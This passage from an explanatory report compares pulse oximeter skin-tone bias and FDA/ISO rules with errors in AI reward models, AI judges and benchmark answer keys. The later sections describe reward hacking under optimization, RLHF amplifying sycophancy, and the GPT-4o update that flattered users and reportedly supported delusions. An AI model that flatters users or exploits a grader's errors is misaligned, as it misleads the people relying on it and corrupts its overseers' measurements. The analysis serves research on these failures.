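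That November, a panel of outside experts told the agency that differences in performance put dark-skinned patients at greater risk. The panel wanted oximeters to be more accurate for everyone and suggested an ARMS limit of 1.5 to 2 points. A second panel met in February 2024 to discuss a better test. FDA staff were then proposing a test with at least 24 volunteers and 480 measurements.

In November 2023, the attorneys general of 25 states urged the FDA to act immediately. Abrams knew of no public reply. The same year, Roots Community Health, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued several oximeter manufacturers. Medtronic, which owns the Nellcor brand, settled and agreed to give its California hospital customers labels and brochures about possible errors on dark skin, MedTech Dive reports. The warnings might lead a doctor to order a blood test, but they do not make any oximeter more accurate.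 Medtronic told the same outlet that it was very confident in its products and that they had always met or exceeded the FDA's expectations, which may well be true, though those expectations required little.

### The 2025 draft

In January 2025, the FDA published a much stricter draft, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025).

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | at least 10 | at least 150 |
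| Pairs of measurements | at least 200 | at least 3,000 |
| Dark-skinned volunteers | 2 people or 15%, whichever is larger | at least 25% |
| Assessment of skin tone | no set method | color scale and instrument |
| ARMS limit | 3.0 or 3.5, depending on the sensor | below 3.0 for all sensors |
| Limit on the gap in bias between skin tones | none | below 1.5 points when SaO2 is above 85%, below 3.5 points from 70 to 85% |

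The minimum number of dark-skinned volunteers rises from two to 38. At least half of them should have a skin-tone angle of −50° or lower, which is darker than the typical dark-skinned patient in EXAKT. Companies should also recruit new people for the test, because an oximeter may do unusually well on the volunteers its makers used to calibrate it.

The draft keeps the ARMS limit at about 3, well above what the 2022 panel wanted, but it makes a more important change to the burden of proof. In an ordinary comparison, a company that tests few people will probably find no significant gap, and readers may take this as good news. Under the draft, the company has to show with statistical confidence that the gap is below the limit, which is harder with a small test because the margin of error is wide.

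If people vary as much as the earlier examples assumed, testing 50 people in each group gives a margin of about 0.6 points, so an oximeter would pass the 1.5-point limit only if its measured gap was below about 0.9. With 18 light-skinned and six dark-skinned volunteers, the margin is 1.4 points, and the measured gap would have to be below about 0.1.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, a UCSF study, compared 34 oximeters. When tested on groups of 24 volunteers, 22 of the devices met the 2013 limit, but only one met the criteria the researchers expected from the FDA. More met those criteria with larger groups, so many of the failures may reflect small samples rather than large errors.

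The same researchers simulated different choices of volunteers and found that 18 of the 34 devices could pass or fail depending on who took part. A company could exploit this by repeating the test with different volunteers. If a device has an even chance of passing each time, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in three tests. The draft makes this harder by recommending that companies take suitable volunteers in the order they become available, and a test on 150 people is also expensive to repeat.

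The FDA's draft oximeter guidance is not yet in force. The agency's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, had oximeters only in the "under construction" category. They moved up in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalizing the oximeter guidance is a second-tier priority for fiscal year 2027, which means the agency aims to publish it if it has the resources.

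The FDA generally aims to act on 80% of draft guidances within three years after comments close and on all of them within five, according to its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. For the oximeter draft, those dates are March 2028 and March 2030. Acting on a draft can mean finalizing it, withdrawing it or asking for more comments.

Even the final version will be a recommendation, and it will mainly affect new devices. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has asked companies to retest oximeters it has already cleared and plans to publish a list of those that perform similarly across skin tones. A company that expects a bad result has little reason to retest, though buyers may become suspicious of models missing from the list.

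### The new international standard and the devices of 2026

The international standard changed first, in April 2026, when ISO published a third edition that lowers the highest permitted ARMS from 4 points and requires manufacturers to determine how much bias differs between skin tones. Companies must also test more volunteers, use a method that ensures people across the range of pigmentation contribute equally to the results, and disclose more about their tests. ISO standards are voluntary, but regulators use them. The FDA's 2013 guidance and its 2025 draft both refer companies to earlier editions for testing details.

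The new standard will probably be easier to meet than the FDA's draft. In the UCSF comparison, 21 of 34 devices passed the ISO criteria the researchers expected, and 22 passed the FDA's 2013 limit. If the final criteria are similar, manufacturers will have to measure the gap, but the standard will remove few models from the market.

Companies sought clearance for new products without waiting for the FDA's final version. In June 2026, Medtronic announced the clearance of a Nellcor system with a new signal processor, which it had tested on people across the full range of skin tones. In the announcement, Medtronic acknowledged that oximeter performance has varied with skin tone and mentioned the new ISO standard. Philips received clearance for a new clip sensor in July, and Masimo (2026) announced the clearance of its smartSET system in October.

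These products must have been in development well before ISO published its standard. Companies may have acted because they expected stricter rules, or because of the lawsuit, the bad publicity or the chance to sell a better device. These events came too close together to separate their effects. There were no binding FDA rules, so they cannot have been the reason.

It is too early to tell how much better the new devices are. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, gives the Philips sensor's ARMS as 1.6 points across diverse skin tones. That is a good overall result, but if the random error were 1.4 points, there could still be a gap of about 1.5 points between light and dark skin, as large as the worst in EXAKT. Buyers need the average error for each skin-tone group, preferably from independent tests.

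### Objections to stricter rules

Some of the researchers who documented the error worry about the FDA's draft guidelines for addressing it. Michael Lipnick, a UCSF anesthesiologist whose laboratory tests oximeters, and his colleagues reviewed the draft in *JAMA* in 2025. According to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, they called it a great step forward but warned that it could have several unintended negative consequences unless the FDA refined it. They said stricter testing could make oximeters more expensive and less available. They also said scientists do not fully understand how pigment causes the error, so companies may not know how to reduce it.

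The cost would matter most in poorer countries. Suppose a health service has $5,000 to equip 20 rural clinics, each of which sees five dark-skinned patients with low oxygen. At $250 each, the median price in the UCSF tests, it can buy an oximeter for every clinic. If the device misses 23% of cases, the clinics find 77 of the 100 patients. With a device that misses only 7%, they would find 93, but at $1,000 each the service could equip only five clinics. If the other 15 found none of their patients, the total would fall to about 23. Under that assumption, the more accurate device helps more patients only if it costs less than about $300.

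Small manufacturers would have to raise prices more than large ones to cover a larger test. If it cost an extra $1 million, a company that sold a million oximeters could recover the money by charging $1 more for each, while one that sold 10,000 would have to charge $100 more. Small manufacturers might stop seeking clearance, which would leave buyers with fewer models.

Abrams replies that several cheap oximeters already perform as well as expensive ones. This is a strong argument for publishing test results, since a poor clinic could then choose an accurate model without paying more. It is a weaker answer to the worry about testing costs, because today's prices do not include a 150-person test. A laboratory with public or charitable funding could test cheap models and publish the results, so buyers would not have to pay the whole cost.

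Labels are also disputed. The draft would let companies state that an oximeter performs comparably across skin tones if it meets the criteria. But an oximeter could pass with a gap of 0.9 points, which in the earlier threshold example would raise the share of misleading readings from 7% to 15% for patients with a true saturation of 91%. A doctor who read "comparable" on the label would not expect twice as many missed cases. Abrams wants the label to state the measured difference between very light and very dark skin instead, though he and Lipnick's group both doubt that many clinicians read such labels.

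The draft also leaves out many of the oximeters that people buy for themselves. It does not apply to devices sold as general wellness, sports or aviation products, which the FDA does not clear (Undark, 2025). Stores and websites sell these without a prescription, and buyers aren't supposed to use them for medical decisions. If stricter tests make medical oximeters more expensive, more people may rely on these products, whose makers don't have to show the FDA any accuracy data.

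## Reward models as measuring instruments that are optimized against

Manufacturers calibrate oximeters on a small sample of volunteers, and regulators have judged the devices mainly by one pooled accuracy figure. AI developers build and check reward models similarly. A reward model takes a question and an answer and scores the answer. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model scores the language model's answers, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

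### From ranked pairs to a score

Developers want to measure how good an answer is. A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which turns the text into a long list of numbers. A final layer combines those numbers into a single score, much as an oximeter turns R into a percentage.

For the calibration, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and have people, or another AI system, choose the better answer in each pair. They then fit the scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

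P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and sigmoid(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

If 73% of raters choose the longer of two equally good answers, the best-fitting reward model scores the longer one a point higher. More choices from the same kind of raters would only make the estimate of that difference more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that a systematic shift in the raters' state can bias the scores in the same way.

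Developers usually check a reward model on pairs of answers held back from training, measuring how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters preferred. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) notes that some models exceed 95% on RewardBench, a widely used set of such pairs. But if the raters like long or flattering answers, a reward model with the same preference does better on the test. For most advice or essays, the only reference standard is more human opinion, whereas doctors can check an oximeter against arterial blood.

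### A length bonus with almost no effect on accuracy

Suppose the quality of answers to a question has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If both are normally distributed, the reward model ranks 85.2% of pairs correctly. Suppose it also makes a systematic error by adding 0.2 points for every 100 words. If length has a standard deviation of 100 words and is unrelated to quality, accuracy falls to 84.3%. With 2,000 test pairs, sampling error is about as large as that drop. If longer answers also tend to be somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.3, accuracy is 85.1%, almost the same as without the length bonus.

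But a language model that learns to add 500 words to every answer gains a full point. To gain as much through quality, it would have to turn an average answer into one better than 84% of the others. The test pairs don't reveal this, because hardly any contain an answer that long.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers can isolate an error of this kind by changing one irrelevant feature of an answer and checking whether the ranking changes. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. To test features such as length and formatting, they had an AI system add the feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. To test gender and race, they put a statement such as "I am a woman" before the better answer. A stronger AI system then discarded pairs in which the changes seemed to have altered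 which answer was better.

They tested seven reward models. The table compares two that were equally accurate on the original pairs.

| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| Correct rankings lost through length | 15.5% | 38.2% |
| … through formatting | 20.4% | 35.2% |
| … through agreement or flattery | 13.7% | 19.8% |
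| … through a statement of gender | 15.2% | 32.5% |
| … through a statement of race | 21.1% | 39.3% |
| Average over all nine features tested | 11.4% | 23.3% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model. But the percentages overstate the systematic error, because rewriting an answer also changes its score randomly. In the Skywork model, 288 correct rankings became wrong and 243 wrong ones became right, a difference that could be due to chance.

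Reward models can be biased toward longer answers or toward shorter ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school math problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words and a correct answer in two versions, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct answer equally often with either version. An older model preferred it more often when it was padded, but several of the newest models preferred it less often. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias among 21 AI judges.

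Fein and colleagues also found that all five of their reward models scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When they added such a phrase to correct answers, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions to which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user, which is a form of sycophancy, and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so an average over all questions could look reassuring.

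Other errors affect only some users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs in mainstream American English, and again after software converted the pairs into African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. When a question asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher, but when the question lacked "is", it scored a response giving out a PIN higher.

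Part of the drop may come from awkward conversions, since speakers of the dialect rated one program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. In a separate test on texts that people had written in both varieties, the reward models showed no consistent preference. That test could not measure accuracy because the texts were mostly social media posts without a question. If 5% of a benchmark's pairs were in African American Language, a 4-point drop on those pairs would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points.

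Elle compared the scores of seven reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans in national surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the South with less formal education. Agreement between reward models is weak evidence that they represent everyone. But the ranks don't show how large the differences between groups are, and the models date from 2023.

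Some of a reward model's preferences come from pretraining, before it is trained on ranked pairs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom".

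Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical pairs. The difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 pairs, but that many did not close the gap with a third family of models, Qwen. These results come mainly from one-word answers, so it is unclear how much the inherited preferences affect longer ones.

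### How training enlarges a small error

A language model in training adapts to its reward model, moving toward whatever the reward model overrates. A patient's blood does not adapt to an oximeter, so a device that reads 1.5 points too high this year will probably read about 1.5 points too high next year.

Developers usually limit this movement with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

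new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k × score)

where k is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's mistaken claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer half a point above every correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.25 and grow by a factor of exp(0.5 × k).

| Strength of optimization, k | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
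|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 93% |

The reward model's error is half a point in every row.

The average error may even wrongly predict which answers optimization will favor. Suppose all corrections score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and 1% score 3. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and weak optimization (k = 1) reduces their share from 20% to 17%. But at k = 2 their share rises to 52%, mostly because of the few that score 3. Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in theory.

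They also tested the basic prediction by generating several answers to each question and keeping the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and rarer on the others. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but picking the best of several answers is simpler than training a model. *CriticHack* (2026) extends the test to full reinforcement learning with visual reward models for robots, and uses the same formula to predict before training which outcomes will become more common.

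In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI had already measured what happens to overall quality. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It ranked 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models. They then optimized against the smaller models' scores and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score fell.

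When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = a / (2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more ranked pairs gave better results.

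Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores still improves quality, though by less than the score rises. With the standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 from the length example, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise must have a different distribution or there was some other kind of error. A systematic error that grows as answers become more unusual would be consistent with the fall.

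The gold score also came from a model, so the experiment does not directly show what people would have thought of the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports a similar rise and fall for methods that train on ranked pairs without a separate reward model.

Developers cannot easily know in advance how much optimization is safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the number of ranked pairs, so a developer cannot use their results to calculate how many are enough. Stopping early limits the damage, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable score. In the 20% example, agreement with mistakes increases from the start of training, when overall quality may still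 be improving.

### Correcting one error can enlarge another

Developers who know about an error can subtract it from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with response length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small language model with the Skywork reward model from the table and deducted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the confidence it expressed rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty had barely changed either figure. One likely reason is that expressions of doubt lengthen answers and tend to score poorly with reward models, so the model could easily raise its score by dropping them.

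The penalty for 100 extra tokens was almost as large as the average difference between the better and the worse answer in a pair, which Zhou and colleagues measured at about 9 points for the same reward model. A milder penalty might do less harm.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that merely shifts the error to another feature, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The proof considers four language models with different habits, all trained with the same corrected reward model. The test scores are identical because the test answers are the same. But each language model produces answers that were not in the test, so after training, the correction has succeeded in one case and lowered the quality of the answers in another. The researchers reviewed 30 published papers on such corrections,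 and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model praised almost any idea and that, according to users, it even supported delusions. OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

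OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes related to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

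Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes 0.4 points off answers that agree with the user and the thumbs signal adds 0.6. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal 30%, these answers lose 0.1 points overall and training makes them rarer. If the weights are equal, they gain 0.1 points and training makes them more common, though neither signal has changed.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each model before launch said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

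The company had to decide whether the testers' impressions outweighed the favorable results. It launched the update because users who had tried it responded well, and later said that launching it was "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage, so users' preference for agreeable answers could skew the reward signal and also make the trial look successful. A nurse who checks one oximeter against another with the same calibration has a similar problem.

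OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

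This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not include measurements of how much each change contributed. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but the company has not published a comparison with a version trained without it.

### Why this error surfaced in days

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and they could easily recognize excessive flattery in its answers without a reference standard. The change was sudden, so users could compare the new answers with those from the week before. It affected people in general rather than one group. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could undo the change without replacing any equipment.

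An error without these features could last much longer. In the experiment with the length penalty, users would have seen shorter, more confident answers, and only those who checked the facts would have found that more of the answers were wrong. Someone who writes in African American Language doesn't see the better answer they might have received by asking the same question in mainstream English. A preference from the base model may be present in every earlier version too, so there is no sudden change to notice.

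Sycophancy could go unnoticed if it grew slowly. If an update raised the rate of agreement with mistaken claims from 20% to 22%, a user would get one extra false confirmation for every 50 mistaken claims, too few to notice. If 500 million users each made one such claim a week, they would get 10 million extra false confirmations every week.

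## Errors in automated graders, AI judges and benchmark answer keys

Reward models' scores go to training software, while people use the scores from other automated graders to admit students, compare AI products or decide whether a new model is better than the last one. The reference standard for an essay is another reader's opinion, and for a test question it is an answer key, which can be wrong.

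### Essay scores

ETS, the nonprofit that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. The program measures features such as grammar, vocabulary and organization, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. ETS sets the weights so that the total matches human readers' scores as closely as possible, which makes those scores both the calibration data and the reference standard.

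E-rater does well on the usual test, since its scores correlate with a human reader's about as highly as two readers' scores correlate with each other. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali of ETS pointed out in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012) that scores can correlate this highly and still differ for particular groups. Most groups in their data got similar scores from people and from the program, but test takers from mainland China got higher scores from e-rater than from people, and African American test takers on the GRE got lower ones.

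These differences had little effect on GRE results because ETS used the program only as a check. If e-rater's score was too far from the human reader's, a second person read the essay. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (2018), Ramineni and Williamson looked for the causes of the differences. Human readers seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a reader might give no more than 2 points out of 6 to an essay that ignores the question, however polished it is, but a program that adds up features could give it a 4.

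ETS could find such differences more easily than a hospital with an oximeter could, because people had read the essays regardless of the program's score and test takers had stated their backgrounds.

Language models can grade essays without any calibration on human scores. Johnson and Zhang, also of ETS, tested this in *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), using more than 13,000 essays by American school students. On a scale of 1 to 6, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8 points and human readers gave 3.7. Adding 0.9 points to every score would correct the overall average but leave Asian American students 0.2 points short, because GPT-4o scored them 1.1 points lower than human readers did. Human readers had rated these students' essays highest, so the larger gap could arise simply because the model gives too few high scores.

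### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

A pairwise judge is a language model that is given a question and two answers, and is told to pick the better answer or declare a tie. A rubric judge rates each answer on listed criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, often from 1 to 5. A typical reward model outputs only a number, but an AI judge can also write an explanation of its verdict.

An AI judge's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence of how it decided. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with correct labels, with the labels switched, or with a credible-looking badge that carried no information. The labels and badges changed both the verdicts and the explanations, although the summaries stayed the same.

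An AI judge can give a wrong verdict because it lacks knowledge or because an irrelevant feature biases it. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 lacks knowledge, while one that accepts a wrong answer because it includes an invented citation is biased. To separate the two causes, Zhou and colleagues measured bias only on pairs of answers that the judge had ranked correctly before they added the irrelevant feature. A more capable judge should make fewer mistakes from lack of knowledge, but it may favor citations just as strongly.

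### Preferences for formatting, length and position

For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) prepared pairs of answers that a fair judge would call a tie. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. In another set, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long.

The first two columns of figures in the table come from these pairs. They show how often the judge chose the formatted or longer answer minus how often it chose the other one, so 0 means no preference. Without ties, +0.76 would mean the judge chose the formatted answer 88% of the time. The last column comes from Norman and colleagues, who showed judges ordinary pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. A judge with no position preference would score 50%.

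| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter | Wins for the favored position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 50.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 54.5% |

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer judges.

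Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it may not be a bias. To check, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by more than 10 points, so the evidence for a bias is good for the judges near 97% but weak for those near 73%.

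The length figures come from 50 pairs per judge, which gives a margin of error of up to about 0.27, so the slightly negative scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o could be due to chance. All five judges could tell padding from substance in at least one situation, choosing the complete answer 88 to 100% of the time when the shorter answer was a cut-off version of it.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in the same five AI judges, which seems to contradict these results. But they calculated the correlation between length and verdict across ordinary chatbot answers, which also differ in many other ways. A judge that favors padding can still show no correlation if the longer answers in the sample happen to be slightly worse. Soumik's test isolates length better because padding an answer changes little besides its length.

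The disagreement is reversed for position. Soumik found almost no preference for either position in any of the five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but used pairs of identical answers. A judge can recognize those as a tie without weighing one against the other, so the test would probably miss a preference that appears only when two different answers are close in quality.

A judge's preference for its own output is harder to measure, because the answers from its own developer's models may actually be better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported such a preference in *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (2024). Soumik's original pairs compared Gemini answers with Claude answers, and the judges did not consistently choose answers from their own family. Soumik could not use those pairs to detect self-preference in GPT-4o or Llama, because neither had written any of the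 answers, so Soumik later added 100 pairs that covered all the judges' families. There is still no generally accepted figure for the size of this bias.

### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same verdict when shown the same answers again, and valid if its verdict reflects their quality. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

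Norman and colleagues found a milder version of this. Qwen 3 8B, a small Alibaba model, scored highest of the 16 judges they tested for reliability, at 0.992 out of 1. Yet when they showed it each pair in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as reliable (0.988) and also clearly biased.

Comparing an AI judge with people is a better test than checking whether it repeats itself, but the result depends on what the people were asked to do. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people ranked by preference, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people on 84.1% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.8%. On JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness, Llama was right on 66.4% of pairs and Claude on 95.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have considered the two judges interchangeable. People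 may prefer a well-written wrong answer, and a judge with the same bias will agree with them.

Norman and colleagues also argue that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, because some of it arises by chance. They recommend a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs, but its kappa was only 0.511. Ties are a more likely explanation for much of the drop than chance agreement, which is the explanation given in the paper reporting these figures. If chance agreement were 50%, kappa would be 0.70, and a kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%. The 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges' main weakness on this benchmark is that they pick a winner when people see a tie, and the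 raw figure doesn't show this because it excludes those pairs.

### Can models judge safety research?

Some AI developers hope to automate AI safety research, which would require models that can tell a good research proposal from a bad one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability by comparing models' choices with those of experienced safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference matched the scores of the other two only an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least 2 points left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%.

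The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favorite in 60% of these pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models were closer to chance, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The 77% is also uncertain, because the estimate often combines scores from two people who each rated only one of the proposals. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but that was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

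One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, a discussion site, calculated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal. The reader also objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before deciding and could not search the web. The models also had no equivalent of the discussion that improved agreement among people. With more time and better tools, the researchers and the models might reach different verdicts.

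The test also has no reference standard beyond the researchers' preferences, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on results instead. Each model designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, a separate coding model ran them, and the score depended on how much computing the first model needed to match an expert. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, though the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

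This result makes it risky to read a low TASTE score as proof of poor judgment. It does not show that the models were right when they disagreed with the safety researchers, because designing experiments and ranking proposals are different skills.

### Panels of judges

Developers often let several AI judges vote, hoping their errors will cancel out. As with any measurements that share errors, adding judges helps only up to a point, and voting can make grading less accurate for some answers.

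Suppose each judge is right on 80% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of pairs where the worse answer has better formatting. These pairs make up a fifth of the test, and the judges' remaining errors are independent.

| | One judge | Majority of nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 80% right | 98% right |
| Worse answer has better formatting | 40% right | 27% right |
| All pairs | 72% right | 84% right |

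The panel looks like a clear improvement overall, although it is wrong more often than a single judge where the judges share a bias.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct for such biases without knowing the right answers. The method identifies patterns in how the judges' scores vary together. It treats one pattern as quality and the others as shared preferences, such as for long answers, then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow quality. Across 12 benchmarks, this reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining the scores.

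It is hard to decide which pattern represents quality. The version of the method for numerical scores chooses the strongest pattern by default. If all the judges responded more strongly to formatting than to accuracy, it would treat formatting as quality and reinforce the bias. As a safeguard, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of answers rated by people, which in effect brings back an outside reference standard.

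### Tests that reject correct programs

Many benchmarks use a fixed answer key or a set of software tests for grading. This avoids an AI judge's preferences, but any mistake in the key affects how every model is graded.

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark in which a model has to fix real problems in open-source software. The model gets credit only if its fix passes a set of automated tests it has not seen. OpenAI knew that some of these tests were faulty, so in 2024 it had three software experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and published the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified.

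Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another, the task described one fault, but the tests covered three.

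Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Scores had risen only 6 points in six months, which led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the test had reached a limit.

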